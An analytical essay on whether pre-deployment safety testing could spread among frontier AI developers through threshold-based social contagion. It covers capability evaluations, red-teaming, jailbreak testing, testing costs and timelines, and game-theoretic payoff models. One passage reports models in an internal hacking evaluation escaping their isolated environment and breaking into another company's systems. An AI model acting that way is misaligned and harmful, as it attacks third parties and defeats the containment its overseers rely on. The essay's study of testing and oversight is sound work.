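# Threshold Models of Social Contagion and the Spread of Pre-Deployment Safety Testing among AI Developers

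## What pre-deployment testing is and what the tipping claim says

Pre-deployment safety testing means checking an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and testing its safeguards, before release. The companies that do it are mainly frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them have also published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about the results. The first frameworks date from late 2023. Much of this testing is voluntary. It takes staff, computing power and time, and a company that skips it can reach the market sooner.

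A company might pay for safety testing because its rivals do. In one family of sociological models, each actor adopts a costly practice only once enough of its peers have, so adoption can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. If safety testing spreads this way, it has a tipping point, and once enough developers test properly, the rest will follow. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* says that Anthropic often cites its own framework as evidence that such a "race to the top" can work. The essay also points out that Meta published a framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is a long delay if the companies were racing.

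### What happens before a release

The central tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, in which testers try to find out what a model could do itself or enable someone else to do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes dangerous capabilities from misalignment, which is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended. A model that behaves as intended can still be dangerous if someone uses it to cause harm.

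One worry about chatbots is that they could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment ranks the possible tests for this from the most informative to the most practical. The most informative would give one group of untrained people the model, give another group only search engines and textbooks, and see who could build the weapon. Nobody can run that test. A laboratory version with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen is possible but slow and expensive. Testers can also have a human expert play the part of the model over chat, then turn the transcripts into automatic questions. The most practical option is to ask the model hard biology questions, which is what most testers did in 2024. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, provided the testers tried hard to draw out its best performance, but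 a good score doesn't settle whether it would make one.

Developers also test a model's safeguards, which are the training that makes it refuse harmful requests and the filters that monitor its conversations. They measure how many harmful requests the model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers. The rest of the testing is red-teaming, in which a dedicated team attacks the system as a hostile user would, and the safeguards pass only if the team cannot get around them.

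A framework ties these results to decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says that once a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, the company must usually show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough before it releases the model or trains it further. Developers call the point at which this requirement applies a capability threshold. This kind of threshold concerns what an AI model can do, whereas a threshold in the contagion models is the number or share of peers who must have adopted a practice before a given actor adopts it.

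The company's own staff do much of the testing. Outside evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, also test some models by agreement with the developer, as do government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their access varies a good deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading answers), grey-box access (seeing some of the model's internals) and white-box access (seeing all of the internals and being able to retrain the model). Outsiders often get only black-box access.

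### An example: GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is fairly detailed. For biology, OpenAI gave the model 322 SecureBio questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. A group of 36 human virologists had averaged 22.1 percent, and OpenAI set its warning line at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, Astra scored above the line on three of four tests of this kind, and OpenAI treated it as "High" in biological risk. It stayed below the line on four harder tests meant to detect the higher "Critical" level.

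To test Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used web browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

The outside tests provide some evidence but not quite confirmation, and OpenAI wrote the document that reports them. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one suite from Irregular, a security firm, while its predecessor solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the model's safeguards, and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. UK AISI, which examined how well overseers can follow the model's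 reasoning, reported that it had little time and could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent.

### Four levels of adoption

"Adopting" safety testing can mean quite different things, and a claim about how it spreads is worth little until one says which. There are four levels:

1. Publishing: the company publishes a safety framework.
2. Testing: it runs the tests.
3. Outside checking: it lets outsiders run tests or check its own.
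4. Holding back: it delays, limits or cancels a release because of the results.

A company can do one of these without doing the next. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, modelrepublic describes a week in which Google appears to have offered users a new model while citing the old model's evaluation, even though Google has a framework. Google said it had run additional safety evaluations.

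Publishing a safety framework takes little beyond drafting time. Following it is harder, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed standards could handicap a developer when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The promises also differ in strength, so a count of frameworks combines rather different commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks, of which nine included conditions for halting a deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents on several dimensions. On governance, it gave Anthropic 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25 and Amazon 21.

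Testing is expensive, though perhaps not by the standards of companies this size. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the attacking models. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that comes to $400,000. A single unpublished software flaw, used to build a hard hacking test, can cost another $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

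The best public benchmark for staff costs is an estimate for a government body. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it, at about $350,000 per technical employee. CAISI had about $15 million. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. A developer tests only its own models but pays more per employee, so a thorough programme might cost tens of millions of dollars a year, though this is only a guess.

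Testing also carries its own risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concludes that release is no longer the most important barrier, since a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a company could fully adopt pre-deployment testing and still test too late to prevent such harm.

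Calendar time is the main constraint on outside testing. Charnock and colleagues list other problems, such as the need for staff to supervise the visitors and the risk that trade secrets leak, but think that companies can manage most of them with methods from other industries. The schedule is harder to manage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and four weeks is a long time for a company in a hurry. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gives three weeks for METR's work on GPT-5 in 2025 and three working days for UK AISI's on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An AI model did much of the research for that list, so individual entries may be wrong. But Charnock and colleagues also report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and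 testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes got days where they used to get weeks. Testers are badly placed to complain because, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said, companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side".

A developer risks losing sales when it holds a model back. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that over several weeks it delayed parts of the development and release of a model it thought might reach the Critical level, while it strengthened the model's protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed the Hugging Face break-in, so test results were not the only cause. At launch, OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group and warned other customers that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. It did not estimate the lost business, which would depend on the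 competition. A month's delay would lose little business if every rival waited too, but perhaps a great deal if one of them had a comparable model on sale.

### The tipping claim

The claim that safety testing can tip breaks into four propositions.

1. Each developer's choice depends on how many of its peers test. In other words, developers have thresholds.
2. There is a critical mass, a level of adoption beyond which further adoption continues without outside pressure.
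3. Beyond that level adoption feeds itself. Each new adopter meets the threshold of the next, in what the literature calls a cascade. Later companies test because earlier ones did, and not because a law or an accident moved them all at once.
4. The new state lasts. Companies go on testing after the original push has gone.

Someone could accept the first of these and reject the rest. The answers may also differ by level. For example, frameworks could spread in a cascade without any company ever holding back a profitable model.

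Even the first proposition is open to dispute. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) supports it with an argument, not data. It argues that a laboratory that submits its safety research to costly checks while its competitors abstain bears the expense and gets nothing in return. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, has a bleaker view of AI development. Under the payoffs that Dasdan assumes, a company does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do. If the same held for testing, no number of companies that tested would be enough to make it worthwhile for another to join them. People tend to conflate the two views, although a true prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point if it is played only once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, refers to the dilemma in its headline and to a "historic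 tipping point" a few lines later.

The idea of tipping is much older than frontier AI. Rural sociologists had noticed that new practices tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few early adopters, then many people, then a few late ones. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why adoption can be so abrupt. People have different thresholds for how many others must act before they do, and a small change in the distribution of those thresholds can produce a very different outcome even when the average preference stays the same. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) treats Granovetter's model as an early account of complex contagion, which is spread that requires reinforcement from several adopters. Climate policy researchers, who were already familiar with tipping points in ice sheets and forests, applied the idea to social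 change. A recent review in that line of research, *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), uses Granovetter's model to explain sudden shifts in technology and social norms.

No published study appears to have fitted a threshold model to AI developers by estimating from their record how many peers each one waited for. The nearest work models idealised races. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), players choose between safe and unsafe development each round, and an unsafe player may be found out and lose its market. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) lets players commit to safety beforehand, with penalties for those who cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms. When neither leads, both pause as long as AI capabilities are not too far ahead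 of safety, and both race once the gap is wider. Their behaviour changes with the size of that gap, not with the number of adopters.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides the closest evidence for the first proposition. In the experiment, a rival's move in the previous round strongly predicted a player's next move, while the player's own previous move barely predicted it. This is good evidence that players in a game respond to each other, but it does not show that a company with a dozen competitors waits for a certain number of them to test before it does. For AI developers, the tipping claim is so far an inference from other fields.

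## How threshold models work, with many actors and with six

Much of that inference goes back to Granovetter's (1978) *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, which models people choosing between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out, when the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. For example, police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large riot than in a small one. A person's threshold is the level of participation at which the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will riot alone.

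The model takes people's thresholds as given and doesn't explain them. For a company, the explanation would have to come from what testing costs and what it brings in.

### Where adoption settles

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below x. If 60 percent of a crowd is rioting now, the people rioting a moment later will be exactly those with thresholds of 60 percent or less, so their share will be F(60%). In general, r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share taking part at time t. The process stops when the next share equals the current one, which means the current share x satisfies F(x) = x. On a graph, the curve F meets the diagonal at each such x.

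Adoption can settle at some of these points but not at others. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, more people are willing to act than are acting, and adoption rises. Where it lies below, fewer are willing than are acting, and adoption falls if people are free to quit, which Granovetter's basic version doesn't allow. So a crossing is stable if the curve goes from above the diagonal to below it, because adoption returns there after a small disturbance. If the curve goes from below to above, the crossing is unstable, and a small disturbance in either direction pushes adoption further that way. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) gives the same rule in terms of slope: a crossing is stable if the slope of F there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. A slope above 1 means that one more percentage point of adopters makes more than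 one additional percentage point of people willing to act.

Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. The curve F then meets the diagonal at about 1, 14 and 100 people. Only the middle crossing is unstable, so the critical mass is about 14 people. A riot started by 10 people who can change their minds shrinks to about one person, while a riot started by 20 grows to include everyone.

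Granovetter kept the mean threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation grew, the riot's final size rose slowly to about six people, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. At that point the two lower crossings merge and disappear, so a riot that starts from zero no longer stalls at a low level. The average person is no more willing to riot than before, but more people have very low thresholds. There are therefore two ways to tip a group. One is to push adoption past the critical mass, for instance by getting several developers to start testing together. The other is to lower a few thresholds until a cascade can start on its own.

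His best-known example is more extreme. It has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the instigator. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. He concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

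*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach all N members of a group: for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. In Granovetter's crowd exactly L + 1 people do, which is the minimum at every step, so a single gap in the thresholds stops the riot. The same condition explains how a willing group can fail to act at all. If everyone has a threshold of 1, they all wait for someone else to start. A handful of developers could be in this position, each willing to test thoroughly as soon as one other company does.

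Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko modeled this by replacing the sharp threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes it, and by letting people quit. A little randomness made the outcomes more predictable, because someone would occasionally join early and carry the cascade over a gap in the thresholds. The effect was much stronger in larger groups. It is therefore less likely to rescue a cascade among six companies, since a small group has few members near the gap who might join early.

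### What networks add

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone responds equally to everyone else. He knew this was often wrong, so he also ran simulations in which people counted friends twice as heavily as strangers. With thresholds from 0 to 99, the riot usually no longer spread to all 100 people, and under most settings the most common result was a single rioter. The crowd with the gap in its thresholds hardly changed, rarely exceeding five to ten rioters. Who influences whom can therefore affect the outcome more than people's preferences do, at least when the original outcome was fragile.

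Later researchers put the actors on explicit networks. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, asked when a single adopter can set off a cascade through a very large network in which each actor watches only a few neighbours. An actor adopts when the share of its neighbours who have adopted reaches its threshold. Hardly anyone in such a sparse network has two early adopters as neighbours, so at first the practice can spread only to actors who need only one adopting neighbour. Watts calls these actors vulnerable. An actor with k neighbours is vulnerable if its threshold is at most 1/k.

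A global cascade requires a connected cluster of vulnerable actors that spans a substantial part of the network. Watts's cascade condition is that the sum of k(k − 1)ρ(k)p(k) over all k exceeds z, where p(k) is the share of actors with k neighbours, ρ(k) is the probability that such an actor is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. As in the condition for an epidemic, a random tie must lead to more than one further tie on average, counting none for actors who are not vulnerable. Once the vulnerable cluster has adopted, actors who needed several adopting neighbours begin to have them, and the cascade can reach nearly everyone who is connected.

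Adding ties helps a cascade spread only up to a point. Ties connect the vulnerable actors to each other, but they also reduce each neighbour's share of influence, until a single neighbour cannot persuade anyone. When every threshold is 18 percent, only actors with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable, and global cascades occur when the average number of neighbours is between about one and six. Near the upper limit, cascades are extremely rare but very large. At an average of 6.14 neighbours, Watts saw one cascade in 1,000 trials, and it spread to the whole network. The shock that started it was indistinguishable from the shocks that died out. A long period without a cascade is therefore weak evidence that none is possible.

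*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions from complex ones. A simple contagion, such as a rumour or a cold, can spread through a single contact. A complex contagion requires contact with at least two different adopters, and repeated contact with the same one doesn't count. Centola and Macy expect complex contagion when a behaviour is costly, risky or controversial, and they suggest several reasons for it. The behaviour may be more beneficial when others do it too, several adopters may make it more credible or more legitimate, and excitement may build up in a crowd. All but the last could plausibly apply to a company considering safety tests.

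They show why overlapping ties matter using a ring of people, each tied to the two nearest people on each side. A single tie across the ring lets a cold reach the far side quickly. It can't carry a practice that people adopt only after seeing two others adopt it, because the person at the other end sees only one adopter. That practice needs three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. Two of them link one person on the far side to two adopters, so that person adopts. The third links a second person there to an adopter, and that person adopts after also seeing the first do so. Replacing local ties with random long ones can even stop the practice from spreading, because it removes the overlap the practice depends on.

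This result came from models, and Centola and Macy knew of no study that had tested it directly. It also depends on fairly strict thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, a 2018 paper, suggests that overlapping ties may lose their advantage when people sometimes adopt before reaching their threshold.

### What counts as a tie between developers

Watts points out that "neighbours" are the incoming signals that matter to a decision. A frontier developer receives such signals from its rivals' safety frameworks and system cards, from the press, from employees who change jobs, and from outside evaluators who work with several companies. Each large developer can read what the others publish, so to a first approximation each one watches all the others, and most of the network theory does not apply. Watts's condition assumes that each actor watches a tiny part of the population,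 and Centola and Macy's bridges join separate neighbourhoods, which do not exist here. Complex contagion is still relevant only in that some companies may have a threshold of two or more. Granovetter's assumption that everyone responds to everyone is fairly reasonable for six companies, though it is doubtful for a riot that spreads across a city.

The approximation could fail if American and Chinese developers mostly watched companies in their own country. They would then form two neighbourhoods, and a single company belonging to both might not be enough to spread testing from one to the other.

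Even when all six developers watch each other, they may not give every rival equal weight. One developer might adopt testing once half of its five rivals have. If two have adopted and it counts all rivals equally, those two make up 40 percent, so it waits. If those two are its closest competitors and it counts them double, they make up four-sevenths of the total weight, or 57 percent, and it adopts. A model that weights all rivals equally would wrongly predict that this developer waits.

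It also matters whether a threshold is a number or a share. Centola and Macy note that actors who have not adopted have no effect under a numerical threshold but count against adoption under a fractional one. A developer that requires three adopters is unaffected when a new company enters the market without testing. A developer that requires 60 percent is satisfied by three adopters out of five rivals but not by three out of six. If developers have fractional thresholds, every new competitor that skips testing makes a cascade harder.

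Finally, a company can respond only to what it can see. A safety framework is public, but the quality of a rival's testing is mostly hidden, and a cancelled release may never become public. Granovetter discusses cases in which enough people have adopted a practice to meet others' thresholds, but the others don't know it and so do nothing. This gives some reason to expect publishing frameworks to spread by imitation more easily than holding back models.

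### Six developers

The number of companies also matters. Suppose there are six developers, and each one's threshold is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 other companies, independently of the rest. There are 6^6, or 46,656, possible combinations. All six adopt only if, when the thresholds are ranked from lowest to highest, the first is 0, the second is at most 1, the third is at most 2, and so on.

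The same condition appears in a mathematical puzzle about parking, a connection Fontanari (2026) uses in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*. In the puzzle, n drivers enter a one-way street with n spaces. Each drives to a favourite space and parks there if it is free, or in the next free space if it is not. Everyone finds a space in (n+1)^(n−1) of the n^n possible cases. To see why, we can add one space and bend the street into a circle. Everyone then always parks, and exactly one space stays empty. By symmetry, the empty space is the added one in one case out of n + 1, and those are the cases in which everyone would have parked on the original street. The circle has (n+1)^n cases, so dividing by n + 1 gives (n+1)^(n−1).

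For six developers, the formula gives 7^5, or 16,807 cases out of 46,656, which is 36 percent. A similar count gives the other outcomes.

| Developers that end up testing | Cases | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,625 | 33.5% |
| 1 | 6,144 | 13.2% |
| 2 | 3,645 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 2,560 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 1,875 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 16,807 | 36.0% |

In a third of cases, no company has a threshold of 0, so none starts testing. In about 30 percent, the cascade starts but stalls part-way. It never stalls at five companies, because no threshold exceeds 5 and so the sixth always joins. It could stall at five if one company refused to test under any circumstances.

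So the same assumptions about developers produce universal testing about as often as they produce none. An observer might conclude that the developers were responsible if all six adopted testing, or irresponsible if none did, even though the difference was due only to chance.

With 100 actors and thresholds drawn from 0 to 99 in the same way, the chance that everyone adopts is only about 2.7 percent, because there are many more places where a gap in the thresholds can stop the spread. Granovetter calculated that a random crowd of 100 has no instigator 37 percent of the time, and that 14 percent of the time it has one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1, so exactly one person riots. Evenly spread thresholds are a borderline case, in which F runs along the diagonal and luck matters even in a large crowd, so these results don't show that small groups generally tip more easily. Away from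 the borderline, random differences in a large population mostly cancel out, and the shape of F determines how far adoption spreads. With six companies they don't cancel out, so the model can give only a range of outcomes.

One company among six can shift the odds of full adoption far more than one person in a city can. If all six developers have random thresholds, the chance that all six adopt is 36 percent. If one developer has a threshold of 0 and the other five have random thresholds, the chance rises to 62 percent. If that developer instead waits for all five of the others, the chance drops to 17 percent.

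The 36 percent figure assumes that developers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 5, which nobody has shown, so it is not a forecast. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 2, all six developers would adopt in 90 percent of cases. If they ran from 1 to 5, nobody would start. The figure also assumes that the thresholds are independent, which is doubtful because the companies face many of the same customers, investors and governments. In the extreme case where all six have the same threshold, they all adopt if it is 0, and otherwise none do.

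### A model of a thousand firms

Most threshold models are about individuals, but Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (September 2026) modeled companies in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*. They simulated 1,000 firms over 100 periods to find out why a profitable digital technology sometimes sweeps through an industry and sometimes stalls. In the basic set-up, each firm watches about four others. Firms with the technology grow by an average of 150 percent per period, though erratically, and the others by 15 percent. A run counts as a cascade only if adoption takes off quickly and reaches at least half of the firms.

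Almirall and colleagues compared three rules for adoption. In the first, firms adopted at random, at a fixed rate. Adoption reached 50 percent in the typical run but never took off. In the second, a firm adopted when enough of its neighbours had, which is Granovetter's kind of threshold. Starting from 1 percent of firms, adoption typically reached 1.2 percent. In the third, a firm looked only at neighbours that were doing better than itself and adopted when enough of those had the technology. This rule produced a cascade in 99 percent of runs.

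The second rule's failure is weaker evidence against Granovetter than it seems, because very few firms had adopted at the start and the average threshold was 70 percent, so a typical firm with four neighbours needed three of them to adopt first. These conditions favour the third rule, because adopters soon outgrow other firms and come to dominate the group that those firms compare themselves with.

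The "misfits" of the title are firms with unusually low thresholds. With the average threshold held at 70 percent, cascades occurred in 20 percent of runs when all firms were alike, and in 86 percent when 5 percent of firms were misfits and the rest had slightly higher thresholds to compensate. Modestly lowering every firm's threshold produced cascades in only 36 percent of runs, but this was a smaller change, so Almirall and colleagues reran the comparison with changes of equal size. Misfits then produced slightly more cascades when the change was small (40 percent of runs against 37), but the general reduction produced more when the change was larger (100 percent against 74). The results support the narrower claim that a receptive minority can start a cascade that a uniform population with the same average would not. The misfits' position in the network mattered more. When misfits and first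 adopters were both placed at random, cascades occurred in 51 percent of runs, and moving the misfits to well-connected positions raised this to 100 percent.

Almirall and colleagues also tested whether their rule is a complex contagion. In the basic set-up it was not. Cascades disappeared completely when a firm had to see at least two successful adopters, so one must have been enough under the original rule. They then let firms watch more neighbours. With 10 to 50 neighbours, the original rule produced cascades reliably. When it adopted, the typical firm could see about 9 successful adopters if it had 20 neighbours and about 25 if it had 50. This is suggestive at best, because a firm that sees nine adopters may not have needed nine. The stricter rule is a better test, and with 50 neighbours and enough initial adopters (roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of firms), it produced cascades in 53 to 68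 percent of runs. Cascades can therefore still occur when firms need to see more than one successful adopter, but less reliably and only with more initial adopters.

With 100 neighbours, the cascades disappeared even under the original rule. Almirall and colleagues connect this to the limited number of relationships that people can manage, but the simulated firms have no such limit. It is more likely that, as in Watts's dense networks, a few early adopters are too small a share of a large neighbourhood.

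Their model is meant to explain a mechanism, not to forecast any industry. It also fits safety testing poorly in one important respect, because its cascades need a large and visible payoff. When adopters grew only twice as fast as other firms, cascades almost vanished. The benefit of safety tests isn't visible in a developer's growth. A closer parallel would require something like major customers refusing to buy untested AI models, so that testing visibly won developers business from rivals that didn't test.

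### What a forecast would need

To forecast a cascade among developers, a forecaster would first have to decide which companies to count and which of the four levels of adoption to forecast. The forecaster would then need to know each company's threshold, how much weight it gives each rival, and what it can observe of its rivals' testing.

The thresholds are the hardest part of the model to measure. Granovetter suggests inferring them from the order of adoption, so that a company that adopts after three others gets a threshold of 3, but he admits that this is circular. If six developers adopt one at a time, the method always gives thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is a perfect cascade. It would give the same result if the developers had ignored each other and a regulator had got each of them to adopt in turn. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people in the street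 put up their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain, without influencing each other. He regards the threshold model as in effect falsified if most people's thresholds are 0 or 100 percent, because their behaviour then doesn't depend on others.

A better approach is to estimate thresholds from one set of cases and use them to predict another. Granovetter reports that David Dozier did this in 1977 with the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier related women's thresholds to their characteristics in 18 villages and then predicted the course of adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of ordinary methods that ignored thresholds. When they explained more than half, the predictions were far better, and many came close to 100 percent accuracy. Some of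 the characteristics could not be measured before the event, however, so this was not quite a forecast. The approach is also hard to apply to AI developers, because there are no other AI industries from which to estimate thresholds.

The model also assumes that thresholds stay fixed while a practice spreads. Granovetter treats them as specific to a situation, so a person's threshold in one riot needn't carry over to the next. A developer's threshold may change with every release, as its lead over its rivals grows or shrinks. The simple model further assumes that a company that would test alongside three others would also test alongside five. But a company might start testing while the practice is spreading and stop once nearly everyone else tests, because it can take advantage of their caution. If the group includes companies like that, the number that test might never settle.

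With only six companies, the measurements would also have to be very accurate. If the thresholds are measured as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the forecast is that all six will test. If the second company's threshold is really 2, only the first will.

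## When the costs and benefits of testing produce a threshold

Whether AI developers have thresholds depends on how the costs and benefits of testing change as rivals start to test. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, developed a method for analyzing such changes five years before Granovetter's paper. The helmet example comes from a *Newsweek* report on professional hockey, published after a player named Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick. Another player told the magazine that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but that he went without one because the other players did. He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets.

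Schelling describes such choices with two curves, which show a player's payoff from wearing a helmet and from going without, depending on how many other players wear one. The player picks the option with the higher payoff. If the helmet curve starts below the other and later crosses it, the number of other wearers at the crossing is his threshold. When players differ, each has his own threshold, and the cumulative distribution of these thresholds is the curve F in Granovetter's rule x = F(x).

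The helmet curve may also stay below the other curve at every point. The player then won't wear a helmet however many opponents do, and so has no threshold.

### A threshold for six developers

The same comparison works for a developer with five rivals. Let x be the share of those rivals that test their models properly. Testing pays when

b + dx > c + s(1 − x) + fx

The gains are on the left. The term b is the gain that doesn't depend on rivals, such as catching a fault before it hurts a customer. The term d is the pressure to conform, which grows as more rivals test and a company that doesn't test stands out more. The costs are on the right. The term c is the cost of testing. While a company tests, rivals that don't test take some of its sales, up to s if none of them test. The term f is the gain from free riding, which a company gives up when it tests. A company that skips the tests can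 still copy its rivals' published methods, benefit from the public trust that their testing creates, and sell its model while they hold theirs back.

Collecting the terms in x gives x(d + s − f) > c + s − b. If d + s is greater than f, the threshold is

x = (c + s − b)/(d + s − f)

Suppose b = 2, c = 3, s = 4 and d = 4, in arbitrary units of profit. A company that tests alone gains 2 and gives up 7, so it loses 5. Each rival that also tests reduces this loss by an amount that depends on f.

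| Gain from free riding (f) | Threshold (x) | Loss made up by each testing rival | Testing rivals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 7, but there are only 5 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a fairly small change in one payoff can determine whether a threshold exists.

If all six companies have these payoffs, none of them starts testing. If f stays at 0 but their values of b are 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 rivals, and all six end up testing. If the second company's b is then lowered from 6 to 5, its threshold rises to 2 and only the first company tests. This is the same gap as in Granovetter's crowd, but here it has a commercial cause, because it appears when one company gets slightly less out of testing.

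When f is greater than d + s, each additional tester makes testing less attractive to the others. With b = 8 and f = 10, a developer tests only if fewer than half of its rivals do. Three of the six developers test, the other three benefit from their testing without doing any themselves, and no push will permanently change that number.

### Coordination problems and dilemmas

When f is 0 or 2, the developers face a coordination problem, because no company wants to start testing alone or be the only one to stop. With f = 0, if four companies commit to testing, the other two will join them, and testing then continues without enforcement. Schelling points out that in such cases it may be enough for people to expect each other to make the better choice.

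When f is 4, a company does better by skipping the tests even if all five rivals test. If four or five companies agree to test, each of them gains by quitting. Adoption here has no critical mass and lasts only as long as something outside the payoffs, such as a contract or a law, enforces it.

This second case is a true dilemma if d is a reward for testing but not if it is a penalty for not testing, a distinction that the formula leaves out. In Schelling's definition, everyone must be better off if all make the costly choice than if none do. If d is a reward, each developer gets 3 when all six test and 0 when none do, so the definition fits. Five companies could then profit from an enforceable agreement, since each would get 1.4, although the sixth would get 4 by staying out. If d is a penalty, each developer gets −1 when all six test, so the developers would prefer that nobody tested, whatever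 the public might want.

Pressure of this kind can also keep companies in a practice that none of them likes. With f = 0 and d as a penalty, universal testing is stable even though every developer would rather go back to no testing. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) call this entrapment, a term they take from the economist Avinash Dixit. Their example is Granovetter's account of delinquent boys who steal cars mainly because they would lose status if they refused. A safety campaigner might still welcome entrapment if it kept AI developers testing.

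Group size can determine whether developers face a dilemma or a coordination problem. Schelling describes a dilemma as a coordination problem with too few people to reach the point where cooperation becomes worthwhile. The last row of the table is an example, because testing would be worthwhile with seven testing rivals and only five exist. Adding two competitors would help only if each tester's contribution stayed at 0.8. In the formula x is a share, so a larger industry reduces each contribution and the dilemma remains.

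Real testing probably has features of both cases. Sharing the cost of an outside laboratory is like paying for Schelling's lighthouse, which a given number of shipowners can afford no matter how many others use the light for free. The problem of lost sales is more like that of his whaling fleet, where restraint becomes pointless for everyone else once enough boats hunt without limits.

Heal and Kunreuther give a general condition for tipping. Under this condition, which economists call increasing differences, each additional adopter raises every other player's gain from adopting by at least some fixed amount. If there are also enough players, some group can tip the rest from no adoption to full adoption, and that group need not include nearly everyone. To test a claim that safety testing will spread by itself, we can therefore ask whether one more company testing makes testing more or less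 attractive to the remaining companies.

### Airlines and the smallest group that can tip the rest

The best-developed answer for safety spending comes from airline security. In 1988 terrorists in Malta put a bomb in a bag and checked it in with an airline that had minimal security. Staff in Frankfurt and London passed the bag on without inspecting it, and the bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) models airlines that can pay to screen their own bags but still carry bags transferred from other airlines. Screening is worth less to an airline if a transferred bag could still destroy its planes. This produces a threshold, because each airline that starts to screen makes screening more valuable to the others.

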